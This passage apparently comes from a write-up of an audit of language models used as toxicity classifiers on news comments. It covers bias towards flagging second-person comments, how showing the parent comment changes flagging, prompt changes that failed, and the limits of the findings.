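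When Haiku saw no parent comment, it flagged slightly more of the toxic replies to toxic comments than of the toxic replies to civil ones, which suggests that the former were not milder. A stricter check compares replies that got exactly the same votes from at least 20 raters. When Haiku saw only the reply, the parent's toxicity made no difference to how often it flagged these replies. When the parent was shown, Haiku flagged replies to toxic comments 8% less often than equally toxic replies to civil ones, and Qwen flagged them 35% less often.

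This is the opposite of the worry that a hostile neighbouring comment makes a model flag an innocent reply. It is also a problem for moderation, because when two users insult each other, a model that reads the exchange may let the second insult through. Under the prompt, the model had to judge the reply's toxicity, not who was at fault, which weakens the defence some people would make that a provoked insult is less blameworthy. The raters who saw the parent comment showed no sign of making this allowance for provocation, though their numbers are small.

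Models may not generally judge a message by contrast with earlier ones. *AMEL* (2026), which studies how accumulated messages shift a model's judgements, found that models leaned towards the tone of the conversation when that tone matched the correct answer for the next item, and away from it when it didn't. If the same held here, a toxic parent would make a model more likely to flag a toxic reply. The difference could come from the set-up, since the audit included a single parent comment in one prompt, while *AMEL* used a long run of earlier messages.

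### Prompt changes that failed

Yue and Vance tried several changes to Haiku's prompt, with results for comments shown alone. The first six rows come from one batch.

| Prompt | False rise (points per level) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.24 | 0.25 |
| Says that addressing someone is not by itself toxic | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| Eight solved examples | 1.53 | 0.27 |
| Sixteen solved examples | 1.58 | 0.24 |
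| Extended thinking before the answer | 2.07 | 0.23 |
| Says that "you" means another reader | 1.31 | 0.24 |
| Rating from 0 to 100, flagging as many comments as the raters | 0.39 | 0.31 |

Telling Haiku about the bias made it worse, and so did letting it reason. This suggests that reasoning may not help a model work out whom a comment addresses. The prompt that explains "you" provides some of the information that a parent comment would, but it made no clear difference.

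The 0-to-100 rating did best, but it changed both the definition of toxicity and the form of the answer. Even with this rating, Haiku flagged harmless comments with four or more second-person words about five times as often as those with none. A simple yes-or-no question helped a little and lowered the false rise from 1.18 to 0.91 in a separate run.

Including eight examples in the prompt increased both agreement with the raters and the false rise, so a team that chose among the first five prompts by agreement would pick one that distorts the trend more than the original does. Overall agreement can't rule out such a distortion. Yue and Vance prove that a model with a kappa of 0.9, far higher than any model or classifier achieved on the news comments, could still produce a slope anywhere between −1.30 and +1.65 while flagging as many comments as the raters. They recommend using human labels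 where they matter most for the trend being measured. In their simulations, about 1,000 well-chosen labels were usually enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend.

None of this shows whether better instructions could help a model use the parent comment. For example, the instructions could be to work out first what the reply is answering, or to avoid judging the reply by comparison with the parent.

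### How far the results reach

The main results come from one collection of English news comments. The bias towards flagging comments that contain "you" also appears, more weakly, on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages. For these sites, Haiku was asked about abuse, hate speech or personal attacks, depending on what each dataset's labels measure. It flagged harmless comments containing "you" 2.9 to 7.8 points more often than other harmless comments, compared with 16.9 points on the news sites. The labels for Reddit and Gab, including those of the Contextual Abuse Dataset, came from people who had read the conversation, so raters' lack of context can't fully explain the bias. In conversations between people and chatbots, a second-person word made no difference. The evidence that the bias grows when the model sees the parent comment comes only from the news comments.

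Another weakness is that different groups of raters labelled the replies with and without the parent comment. The share of relabelled replies marked toxic fell from 7.2% without the parent to 1.2% with it. Xenos and colleagues found that only 5.3% of yes-or-no labels changed, which is too few to explain a six-point fall, so the two papers must use different rules for counting a reply as toxic, probably when votes are tied. Some of the apparent leniency therefore comes from the counting rules, in addition to differences between the two groups of raters. Haiku would still be over-flagging even if 7.2% of the replies were toxic in context, because at least three quarters of its flags on them would be wrong.

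The choice of models limits the results too. Four of the five open models have only seven or eight billion parameters, and all five date from 2024 or 2025. The only commercial models are Haiku and Sonnet, so the audit doesn't cover the larger Claude models or those of OpenAI and Google. Every model saw at most one earlier comment, so the audit can't show whether the rest of the thread would have helped. A parent comment that begins "No, you said…" may show that there is a dispute but little about what it is.
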